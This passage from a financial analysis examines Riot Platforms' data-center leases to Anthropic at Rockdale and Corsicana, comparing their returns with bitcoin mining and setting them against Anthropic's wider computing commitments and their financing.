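Anthropic's first-year rent is an estimated $339 million. At Riot's forecast margin, that would leave $271 million to $305 million after running costs, or $1.4 million to $1.6 million per megawatt of critical IT capacity. The mining figure counts all the power that Riot's sites drew, so the comparable figure for the lease should count the roughly 250 MW that Anthropic's building will need from the grid. That would be $1.1 million to $1.2 million per megawatt.

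The building would cost $2.2 billion, or $8.8 million per megawatt of grid power, about nine times what Riot paid per megawatt for its mining machines. But it should last much longer. Spread evenly over 20 years, the cost would be $110 million a year. After deducting that, Riot would still earn at least $640,000 per megawatt from the lease in its first full year.

Riot also has to give up the mining income from the same 250 MW, about $43 million a year at the second-quarter rate. After that loss, the lease would add $228 million to $262 million a year, a return of 10 to 12 percent on the construction cost. That is a good return if Riot can borrow at around 7 percent, but much less dramatic than the sixfold difference suggests.

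Most of the first year's income would go to lenders. After the $179 million debt payment estimated earlier, Riot would have $92 million to $126 million left, or two to three times what it earns from mining with the same power. The advantage of leasing should grow, because the rent rises every year and mining machines wear out. Replacing the machines on 250 MW would cost about $80 million a year at Riot's recent rate of depreciation.

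The lease is well timed because Riot would soon have had to replace many of its mining machines anyway. By the end of 2027, it will have depreciated three-quarters of the remaining value of the machines it owned in June 2026. Riot is already buying fewer machines, and paid $48.7 million toward new ones in the first half of 2026, compared with $92.3 million a year earlier.

Mining is also likely to get more expensive between the first and second deliveries to Anthropic. Bitcoin's rules halve the number of new coins in each batch about every four years, and the next halving is due in spring 2028. If nothing else changed, Riot's direct cost per coin would double from $49,912 to almost $100,000. Some competitors would probably shut down, leaving more coins for the remaining miners, but Riot can't count on that to offset the whole increase.

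### The third quarter was better for mining

In the third quarter, Riot's direct cost fell to $39,265 per bitcoin, according to 品傳媒. Riot mined 1,637 coins worth an average of $70,855 each, so it earned about $51.7 million before depreciation, about 50% more than in the second quarter.

Nearly half of that $51.7 million came from curtailment credits, which Riot earned by switching machines off. The credits totaled $24.7 million, up from $10.1 million in the second quarter. Per coin mined, they rose from $6,300 to about $15,100, and that increase accounts for more than four-fifths of the fall in cost. Without credits in either quarter, the cost of mining a coin would have fallen only slightly, to about $54,400.

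The table compares the two quarters with the lease, per megawatt of grid power. It spreads the cost of Anthropic's building over 20 years and assumes that Riot used as much power in the third quarter as in the second.

| Per megawatt of grid power, yearly rate | Mining, Q2 2026 | Mining, Q3 2026 | Anthropic lease, estimated first full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $0.56 million | $0.57 million | $1.36 million |
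| Left after running costs | $0.17 million | $0.26 million | $1.08–1.22 million |
| Left after depreciation | –$0.15 million | –$0.06 million | $0.64–0.78 million |

The third-quarter rate probably overstates what mining earns over a full year, because summer is when Texas is most likely to need miners to switch off. Over the first nine months of 2026, Riot earned an annualized $220,000 or so per megawatt before depreciation, assuming the same load throughout.

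*Riot Platforms Sold 79% of Its Bitcoin Last Quarter* (Daodu, 2026) put the third-quarter mining loss after depreciation at $37.7 million. That figure appears to leave out curtailment credits, which reduced the loss to about $13 million. Mining may have been breaking even when the article came out on 4 November, since bitcoin was trading at $80,360, slightly above Riot's third-quarter cost of $78,805 per bitcoin, including depreciation.

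### What Riot gives up

A miner's income rises with bitcoin's price, while most of its costs stay the same. Riot earned about $96 million from mining before depreciation in the third quarter of 2025, when its coins were worth an average of $114,361 each. If it was also using about 800 MW then, it earned at an annual rate of about $470,000 per megawatt, less than half of what the lease should earn.

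Riot was doing exceptionally well at the time. Riot Platforms (2025) reported record quarterly revenue of $180.2 million and a net profit of $104.5 million. Kansal noted that analysts expected 2025 revenue to rise 76 percent, to $662 million. Riot announced its first data center buildings at Corsicana alongside those quarterly results, so it did not turn to data centers simply because mining had become unprofitable.

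Based on Riot's second-quarter output and costs, bitcoin would have to be worth about $188,000 to $205,000 for mining to match the lease before capital costs. Its record price is $126,080, set in October 2025. Including depreciation on the machines and debt payments on the building lowers the required price to between $137,000 and $155,000.

Bitcoin could well pass those prices in the next 20 years. But a higher price attracts more mining machines, so each miner gets a smaller share of the coins. Riot would probably produce fewer coins unless it bought more machines too, so the price needed to match the lease would be even higher.

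If bitcoin did become that valuable, Riot could not take the power back from Anthropic. It would also lose the freedom to switch off, which earned $55.8 million in credits across the company in the first nine months of 2026. A miner can limit its losses by shutting down when prices are bad, but a landlord with a mortgage has to keep the building running and pay its lenders.

Riot still mines bitcoin, which brought in $116 million of its $181.4 million revenue in the third quarter. But on the August call, Les said the company's main goal was to lease out all its power, and it had already written off some unfinished mining construction at Rockdale.

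### Selling the bitcoin

Riot held about 18,000 bitcoin at the start of 2026 and sold most of them to pay for data centers. By the end of September it had sold 20,264 coins, including newly mined ones, for about $1.5 billion, or $74,000 each. It had 2,418 left, worth about $202 million.

Riot's bitcoin sales sped up through the year. It still had 15,679 coins after the first quarter, according to MarketBeat. Its holdings and mining output imply that it sold about 3,800 coins in the first quarter and 5,900 in the second. It sold 10,599 in the third quarter, when it signed Anthropic's lease.

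The money was for developing Corsicana and paying Riot's ordinary expenses as well as for Rockdale. Riot's earlier purchase of the Rockdale land, also paid for with bitcoin, saved about $130 million in future rent, according to Riot Platforms' *RIOT Q4 2025 Earnings Call*.

At the price on 4 November, the 20,264 coins would have brought in about $1.63 billion, or $130 million more than Riot received. They could become worth far more, but Riot would have lost money by waiting if the price had fallen. NewsBTC described the sales as trading bitcoin's possible gains for steadier contracted income, while taking on the risks of construction and of depending on a few customers.

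Selling shares instead would have diluted existing shareholders. At $16 each, Riot would have had to issue about 94 million shares to raise $1.5 billion, increasing its share count by more than a quarter. It issued none in the first nine months of 2026. It also repaid its $200 million bitcoin-backed loan from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

Riot can't raise this much from bitcoin again. Even if the price doubled from its September level, its remaining 2,418 coins would be worth only about $400 million. Riot has also been selling all the bitcoin it mines each month, but mining earned $51.7 million in the whole third quarter, about half of what Anthropic's building will cost in an average month of construction. Riot also has to pay its head-office staff and other overheads out of that money.

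### What happened to the shares

Riot's shares closed at about $19.40 on 10 August, down 5.46 percent for the day. After the company announced the lease that evening, they rose 25 percent to $24.30, The Block reported. Riot had about 350 million shares, judging by its reported loss per share, so the rise added about $1.7 billion to its market value.

That was slightly more than the lease seemed to be worth. Discounted at 8 percent, the rent left after running costs would exceed the construction cost by about $1.0 billion to $1.6 billion. Investors may also have been reacting to Riot's announcement the same evening that it had signed a non-binding letter of intent with a single tenant for its entire Corsicana campus.

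By 3 November the shares had fallen to about $14, which was 42 percent below the after-hours price in August and 27 percent below the closing price just before the announcement. Investors valued the company at almost $2 billion less than before they knew about the lease.

The cause of the fall in Riot's shares is uncertain, but bitcoin's price is unlikely to explain it. Bitcoin reached a 90-day low on 16 August but then recovered, and it was near $80,000 in early November. Worries about financing, including the unfinished backstop for Anthropic's rent, are a more likely cause. TeraWulf's shares had fallen too, so investors may have been losing confidence in this kind of company.

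The shares recovered some of the loss when Riot announced the Corsicana lease on 4 November. In premarket trading they fell more than 6 percent and then rose more than 20 percent, according to 每日经济新闻's *Riot Platforms美股盘前大幅走强，现大涨超20%* (2026). Later that morning they were up 13 percent, at around $16. *Riot Platforms Jumps 12% as AI Data Center Bets Lift Bitcoin Miners* (Moadel, 2026) reports that they rose another 12 percent two days later while bitcoin barely moved. Riot's share price now seems to depend more on its data center leases than on bitcoin.

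### Other miners making the same move

Other bitcoin miners have working grid connections, and TeraWulf, Hut 8, IREN, Cipher Digital and Core Scientific have all moved into AI data centers. Their results so far suggest that the rent can be very good once a building is open, but that investors are wary of the years before it opens.

Core Scientific is the best example of a miner that has made the change. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, after bitcoin's price collapsed and the company's power costs rose, and emerged in January 2024. Less than three years later, it earned $215.4 million in one quarter from housing other companies' computers, according to NewsBTC. That was nearly 60 percent more than in the previous quarter.

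Core Scientific's revenue also gives a rough check on Anthropic's rent. It works out to about $148 per kilowatt-month across the 485 MW the company was billing for, the same as the estimated starting rent at Rockdale. The match is partly luck, because Core Scientific was probably not billing for all 485 MW throughout the quarter, which would make the true price higher. Its revenue may also include resold electricity. Still, Core Scientific, a former miner, is already collecting roughly the rent that Riot expects from Anthropic.

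MARA Holdings, another large American miner, has kept much more of its bitcoin and is further behind with AI tenants. Its revenue fell 34.9 percent to $164.2 million in the third quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MARA Holdings Q3 2026* (2026). MARA mined slightly more bitcoin per day than a year earlier, but the average price was 37 percent lower, which alone reduced revenue by $94.8 million. Two data center leases that might have offset some of the decline could be delayed until 2027.

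MARA kept its bitcoin that quarter, and the coins gained $885.3 million in value on paper. It reported a profit when analysts had expected a loss. The 11,380 coins Riot held at the end of June would have gained about $285 million by the end of September if it had kept them all. Riot reported a net profit of $4 million. MARA can still sell its coins to build data centers, but it will have less to spend if the price drops first.

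Investors do not treat all the miners moving into AI alike. Before the market opened on 4 November, Riot was up 20 percent, while Cipher was down 13 percent and MARA 5 percent, according to *Riot Platforms Soars 20% on Earnings and $28 Billion Corsicana AI Lease* (Moadel, 2026). In its results that day, Hut 8 (2026) stressed that it had secured more funding without issuing new shares. Its stock rose 12 percent on 6 November, as much as Riot's, while MARA's rose 4 percent.

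## Anthropic's other sources of computing power, and its second Riot lease

Rockdale will be a small part of Anthropic's computing supply. The $9.1 billion rent is about 1 percent of the $900.9 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, mostly on computing. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs averaged $107 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the estimated first-year rent at Rockdale equals about three days of those costs. Riot became a more important supplier in November, when Anthropic leased another 910 MW at Corsicana on quite different terms.

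### Anthropic's main contracts

Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before listing its shares in the United States. It is dated 26 October, and Anthropic amended it on 2 and 10 November.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft are among Anthropic's largest suppliers of computing power. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, though it can cancel any part of the Microsoft contract that Microsoft has not delivered. The Amazon deal secures up to 5 gigawatts, Axios reported in *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). That is about 26 times the capacity at Rockdale, although the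 two figures may not measure power in the same way.

Anthropic is also securing chips. Inter Capital puts Anthropic's supply of TPUs, Google's AI chips, at about 3.5 GW from 2027 through 2031, with the chip company Broadcom as Google's partner. AMD, Riot's other tenant at Rockdale, is due to supply up to 2 GW of chips from 2027, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out*.

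Other suppliers rent Anthropic complete computing systems. The best known is SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now includes xAI. The first contract, from May 2026, costs $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total. Aesop Academy (2026) describes the capacity as roughly 300 MW near Memphis. News reports in August listed this contract, as the xAI agreement, beside the Riot lease. Anthropic has since signed more contracts with SpaceX, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the total at up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

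Anthropic has a six-year contract with the cloud company Nscale for about 460 MW in West Virginia. It also has a six-year contract with Volta Infra for 133 MW in Norway, according to Forkast. The Volta contract's exact signing date is uncertain, but it was no later than August, when Outlook Business and Wallstreetcn both listed the contract in their coverage of Riot.

Anthropic also leases buildings and arranges the chips separately. Besides Riot, its landlords include TeraWulf. Their 20-year lease in Kentucky covers roughly 401 MW, due across 2027 and 2028, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. The research group Epoch AI reports that Fluidstack is providing five more data centers with 1.43 GW of critical IT capacity.

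| Supplier | Date | Size | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cloud services and chips from large technology companies** | | | |
| Google, cloud | March 2026, amended through October | Not public | At least $121.3 billion through July 2033 |
| Google and Broadcom, TPUs | April 2026 | About 3.5 GW | Not public as one figure |
| Amazon | April 2026 | Up to 5 GW | At least $110.0 billion through April 2036 |
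| Microsoft | November 2025 | Not in the figures above | At least $44.9 billion through June 2033 |
| AMD | By November 2026 | Up to 2 GW | Not public |
| **Computing capacity from other suppliers** | | | |
| SpaceX (xAI) | May to October 2026 | About 300 MW in the first contract | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029, including the first $45 billion |
| Nscale | By October 2026 | About 460 MW | About $45 billion over six years |
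| Volta Infra | By August 2026 | 133 MW | $10 billion over six years |
| **Buildings and powered land** | | | |
| Fluidstack | Financed mostly in early 2026 | 1,430 MW | Not public |
| TeraWulf, Kentucky | July 2026 | About 401 MW | $19 billion over 20 years |
| Riot, Rockdale | August 2026 | 191 MW | $9.1 billion over 20 years |
| Riot, Corsicana | November 2026 | 910 MW | About $28 billion over 15 years |
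| Theseus Infrastructure | August 2026 | Not public | Not public |

Adding up these values would be misleading because the Amazon figure is a minimum and covers working computers, while the Riot figures are rent for sites where Anthropic still has to install computers. Adding up the sizes would count some power twice, because some of the TPUs from Google and Broadcom will go into Fluidstack's buildings.

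Anthropic's newest kind of supplier is Theseus, a venture it announced with Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, a Singapore sovereign wealth fund, on 10 August 2026, the same day as the Rockdale lease. Theseus will develop, operate and lease purpose-built data centers, starting in the United States, according to Telecompaper's *Anthropic brings in Macquarie, GIC to fund new data centres*. Macquarie's funds and GIC own Theseus and will provide most of the equity for each project, according to 金融界's *Anthropic联合麦格理GIC，布局AI算力数据中心！暂未披露投资金额* (2026). Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, summed up Anthropic's part as paying rent and covering the local electricity bill.

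Anthropic has promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause. The promise is not limited to Theseus, so it ought to apply at Rockdale too. It would be hard to enforce there, because it is difficult to separate one building's effect on Texas power prices from other causes.

Theseus could eventually compete with Riot for Anthropic's business. It has patient investors and no mining business to support, but it will need sites with power, and Riot already has two.

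### What the same power costs in other contracts

Anthropic's lease with TeraWulf is the closest match to Rockdale. It is worth $19 billion over 20 years, or about $197 per kilowatt-month, almost the same as Rockdale's average of $199. Two landlords in different states seem to have agreed to these prices within about a month of each other, which suggests that $199 was the going rate for a 20-year lease. The comparison is rough because the two leases may divide running costs differently.

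Complete computing systems cost far more per kilowatt. The Volta contract averages about $1,040 per kilowatt-month and the Nscale contract about $1,360. Those prices include chips that Anthropic would have to obtain separately at Rockdale.

A fair comparison has to add the cost of chips and electricity to the rent. The chips for Rockdale would cost an estimated $5 billion to $7 billion. If their owner financed them with a five-year loan at 8 percent, the payments would be $1.25 billion to $1.75 billion a year. The first year's rent adds about $339 million, and electricity at Riot's own price adds about $79 million. The total is $1.7 billion to $2.2 billion a year, or roughly $730 to $950 per kilowatt-month.

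On these assumptions, Rockdale would be 9 to 30 percent cheaper than Volta and 30 to 46 percent cheaper than Nscale. Anthropic would also have to pay for staff, repairs and high-speed networking, which could offset much of the saving against Volta. And it would bear the risk of chips arriving late or breaking down, which a supplier of complete systems has to price into its contract.

SpaceX appears to charge the most. If the first contract covered only 300 MW, it would cost about $4,170 per kilowatt-month, more than four times the high estimate for Rockdale. But Cape Fear Advisors describes the contract as covering capacity at two clusters of data centers, so the price per kilowatt is probably lower. Anthropic was also paying for computers that already existed, under a contract it could leave on 90 days' notice.

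Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity of this kind in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of what it will pay Riot for Rockdale over 20 years. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. This spending was one of the two main reasons Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

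### Why Anthropic leases buildings itself

Under its newer approach, which it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips and puts them in dedicated data centers that other companies run. The first of these data centers opened in 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Rockdale appears to follow the same pattern, although no public document describes it as an Anthropic Direct site.

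Anthropic's main stated reason is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). It says customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had, and that it has underestimated its own needs. It normally arranges computing 12 to 18 months ahead. The 16 months between the Rockdale lease and the first delivery fall within that range, but Anthropic can choose the chips after signing the lease.

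Leasing the building before buying chips makes sense because an empty building costs much less than idle chips. If Rockdale were ready six months before Anthropic needed it, Anthropic would waste about $170 million in rent. If it had also bought $6 billion of chips with a five-year life, the chips would lose about $600 million in value over that time.

Cost is another reason. Anthropic expects Direct to bring "long-term economic advantages", Forlini reported, and plans to replace some of its short-term capacity as the new buildings open. The rough estimate for Rockdale supports the expected savings but doesn't prove them, because they depend heavily on what Anthropic pays for chips and how steadily it uses them.

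Anthropic also wants to depend less on its competitors. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell their own AI products, and Anthropic warns investors that these companies could put their own computing needs first or learn about its plans from its orders. SpaceX is also a competitor, and PitchBook (2026) estimated that moving off SpaceX's computers in an emergency would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

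Either side can end the SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice once their initial periods run out in January and March 2027. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) pointed out that this capacity could therefore be gone by the end of May 2027. Riot is not due to deliver anything to Anthropic until September. SpaceX has good reason to keep the business, though, because one customer brought in 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic.

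Leasing directly gives Anthropic control over its buildings, but it still needs its suppliers' chips and credit. Google makes many of the chips and is supporting TeraWulf's debt, and Epoch AI found that Google also gave conditional support for Fluidstack's rent. Broadcom backs much of the roughly $35 billion of debt that paid for the first TPUs. Forlini lists Broadcom, Google and Amazon as sources of up to $77 billion in potential financing.

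Anthropic gets more freedom to choose its chips at Rockdale. It runs its models on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has written software that assigns each job to a suitable one. In principle, it could install whichever family offers the best price in 2027, but the choice is narrower in practice because Riot has already finalized the design.

### A 20-year building for five-year chips

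In exchange for this control, Anthropic takes on very long commitments. Some of its power and data center contracts run for 20 years, while its leases for Broadcom equipment run for five. If it replaces the chips at Rockdale every five years, the building will have housed four generations of them by 2048.

Global Data Center Hub points out that chips provide some security for their own lease, because a lender can repossess and sell them, whereas a long power contract depends almost entirely on the tenant's ability to pay. Rockdale falls between the two, because Riot could lease the building to someone else, though perhaps at a lower rent.

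The lease is less risky for Anthropic than one might expect from its 20-year term. Rent would be only 16 to 20 percent of the estimated yearly cost of running Rockdale, and most of the rest is for chips. A bad choice of chips would therefore do more financial damage in the first five years than a bad choice of building. If demand falls, though, Anthropic can stop buying chips but must keep paying rent.

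Some of Anthropic's other long contracts look riskier. It has agreed to pay for fuel at certain sites with their own gas-fired power plants, with no cap on the price, and has guaranteed up to $500 million of one data center company's power purchases. The published terms for Rockdale, which takes its power from the grid, don't suggest any similar commitment.

### Whether demand will cover the commitments

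The $900.9 billion is the latest of several totals. In October, before Anthropic had published an overall figure, Forlini counted $542 billion to $567 billion of commitments, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted as much as $750 billion. Both used the same document, which contained several overlapping measures. Anthropic published a total of $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later.

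The $5.5 billion increase is much smaller than the $28 billion Corsicana lease, which Riot announced between those two dates, so Anthropic had probably already counted most or all of that lease.

Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic expects a total of $451.6 billion to come due by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The Rockdale rent continues until 2048, but the last two and a half years come to only about $1.5 billion.

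Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. But the company spent 58 cents on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the previous quarter.

Kahn worries that Anthropic has fixed bills but customers who can leave. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or cancel with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, equal to 15 percent of the $70.7 billion due over the year from September. The company told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

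How comfortable the next year looks depends on the growth rate. Cape Fear Advisors noticed that revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, less than the $6.8 billion it gained in the second. It worked out two paths for the following four quarters, one on which growth keeps slowing and one on which it continues at the third quarter's pace:

| | Growth keeps slowing | Growth continues at the third-quarter pace |
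|---|---|---|
| Revenue over four quarters | $81.7 billion | $193.6 billion |
| Commitments due, as a share of revenue | 87 percent | 37 percent |

Anthropic could get through the first of these. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice what falls due in the year, not counting any money from its share offering.

The commitments will be harder to pay for in later years, averaging about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. To pay that and still spend only 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, or three times its third-quarter pace. Anthropic could well reach that, having just grown twelvefold in a year, but it expects its growth rate to fall.

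Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the general criticism in December 2025 by saying that the company had to order computing power years before it knew how much revenue would result. Ordering too little would send customers to competitors, while ordering too much might leave the company unable to pay. Anthropic therefore planned around a weak outcome, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. Fortune (2026) also quoted his earlier remark that he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center".

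That is a sensible policy, but Amodei described it before Anthropic signed most of these contracts. In the first half of 2026, the least it was bound to spend on purchases grew almost fivefold, from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion, and the leases it had signed but not started grew from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. Its forecasts have surely risen too, but without seeing them, outsiders can't tell whether a cautious planner would still commit to $900.9 billion.

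Anthropic may never owe all of the $895.4 billion in the earlier total. About $213.8 billion of it depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing or a site, or falls under contracts that one side can already end. Anthropic is also persuading large customers to sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments in exchange for lower prices.

Those conditions bring a different risk, that Anthropic won't have enough computing power to serve its customers. Anthropic warns that suppliers who depend on borrowed money may deliver late, raise their prices or fail to deliver. In October Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that rely on AI data centers for most of their revenue. Musk had a commercial interest in saying so, because SpaceX sells Anthropic capacity that is already running, but Riot's search for a credit backstop gives the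 claim some support.

Anthropic could pay Rockdale's rent of $339 million a year out of its cash for a very long time. The danger to Riot is that Anthropic's much larger bills could use up that cash first.

### The lease at Corsicana

Riot's second lease to Anthropic, announced on 4 November 2026, covers all 910 MW of critical IT capacity at Corsicana. Riot supplies land and power, and Anthropic installs its own modular units. These are data center sections with power and cooling equipment inside, built and tested in a factory and then trucked to the site.

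| | Rockdale | Corsicana |
|---|---|---|
| Critical IT capacity | 191 MW | 910 MW |
| What Riot supplies | A finished data center | 332 acres of land with power |
| First term | 20 years | 15 years |
| Rent over the first term | $9.1 billion | About $28 billion |
| Rent with both five-year extensions | $16.1 billion | About $54 billion |
| Starting rent per kilowatt-month | About $148 (estimate) | $130 (reported) |
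| Construction cost per megawatt | $11–12 million | About $6 million |
| Riot's forecast NOI margin | 80–90 percent | About 99 percent |

The lease is triple-net, and Anthropic pays rent on all 910 MW regardless of how much it uses.

Riot's quarterly filing reportedly lists a base rent of $130 per kilowatt-month, rising 3 percent a year. For 910 MW, that is $1.42 billion in the first year. Rent over fifteen years would total 18.6 times that amount, or $26.4 billion, which is $1.6 billion less than Riot's figure.

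The staged delivery probably explains most of the gap. Riot is due to hand over the site in three stages between September 2027 and July 2028. If the 15-year term starts at the final delivery, as the 20-year term does at Rockdale, Anthropic will pay about $0.7 billion in rent before the term begins. If the yearly increases are also timed from the first delivery, they will apply to the full 910 MW ten months sooner, adding another $0.7 billion. The total would then be $27.7 billion, which rounds to $28 billion.

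The same method gives $53.7 billion with both extensions, again close to Riot's $54 billion. It also fits the average rent of $1.8 billion a year that 品傳媒 reported, whereas dividing $28 billion by exactly 15 years gives nearly $1.9 billion. This is a guess, because other charges could produce similar totals, but no large hidden payment is needed to reach $28 billion.

### Who finances Corsicana

Riot plans to contribute $2 million per megawatt, or $1.8 billion, of the estimated $5.5 billion construction cost. Anthropic is to reimburse the other $3.6 billion in stages through a non-recourse project loan, whose lenders can claim the project but not Riot's other assets. Riot still seems to treat this money as its own cost, to be repaid out of the rent. It calculates its forecast return of 33 percent a year by dividing the average net operating income by the full $5.5 billion.

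If the loan falls through, Anthropic must provide the money and recover it through rent credits, which reportedly bear 12 percent interest. Spread evenly over 15 years, the credits would reduce the rent Riot receives by about $534 million a year, compared with annual payments of about $400 million on a bank loan at 7 percent. If Anthropic could instead use them to offset all its rent from the start, Riot would collect almost nothing for about three years.

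This arrangement is expensive for Riot, so Riot has a strong reason to find a cheaper loan. It also gives Anthropic some protection if Riot can't find one, and makes the project less dependent on banks than Rockdale is. Anthropic has the cash to lend $3.6 billion and would earn a good return on it.

Riot must still find its own $1.8 billion. At the end of September it had $950.2 million in cash and bitcoin, including $79.2 million of restricted cash. The first 400 MW would require $800 million at $2 million per megawatt, and Riot also expects to put $30 million to $280 million into Rockdale after borrowing against AMD's space. Riot may just be able to pay for both. The rest should be easier to fund once the first 400 MW is earning $624 million a year in rent.

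### What each lease leaves to the tenant

Anthropic takes on more of the construction at Corsicana, but the starting rent is only about 12 percent below the estimate for Rockdale, even though Riot's construction cost per megawatt is about half as much. If a complete data center costs the same at both sites, Anthropic's modular units would cost roughly $5 million to $6 million per megawatt, or about $5 billion in all. Paying for them over 15 years at 7 percent would add about $50 per kilowatt-month. This would bring Anthropic's facilities cost at Corsicana to about $180 per kilowatt-month, compared with $148 at Rockdale, before counting the running costs that the Rockdale rent partly covers.

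Speed and size are the most likely reasons to accept this. Riot expects to deliver the first 400 MW at Corsicana ten months after announcing the lease, while at Rockdale it allowed 16 months for 96 MW. A company paying heavily for short-term computing can justify a higher rent if the site opens sooner. Few landlords can offer 910 MW in one place. Anthropic's units may also cost less than this estimate, since factories can build many identical ones.

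The two leases treat delays differently. If the halls at Rockdale are late, Riot collects no rent. At Corsicana, Riot is responsible for delivering the power on time, but Anthropic must start paying rent within 60 days of receiving each powered site, apparently even if its modular units have not arrived. Rent on the first 400 MW would be $52 million a month.

At Corsicana, Anthropic bears almost all the risk of inflation in running costs, which Riot bears at Rockdale. Anthropic also bears the risk of most cooling or backup power failures, because the equipment will be in its own units. In exchange, Anthropic can design the units around its chips and change them without asking Riot to rebuild a hall.

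Anthropic is committed to Corsicana for 15 years, rather than the 20 at Rockdale, but the rent in the first full year will be more than four times Rockdale's. If Anthropic left early, Riot would have less money invested in each megawatt at Corsicana than at Rockdale, but also less to offer the next tenant. A new tenant could move its computers into a finished building at Rockdale, but at Corsicana it might find only land, substations and cables, and have to bring its own data center.
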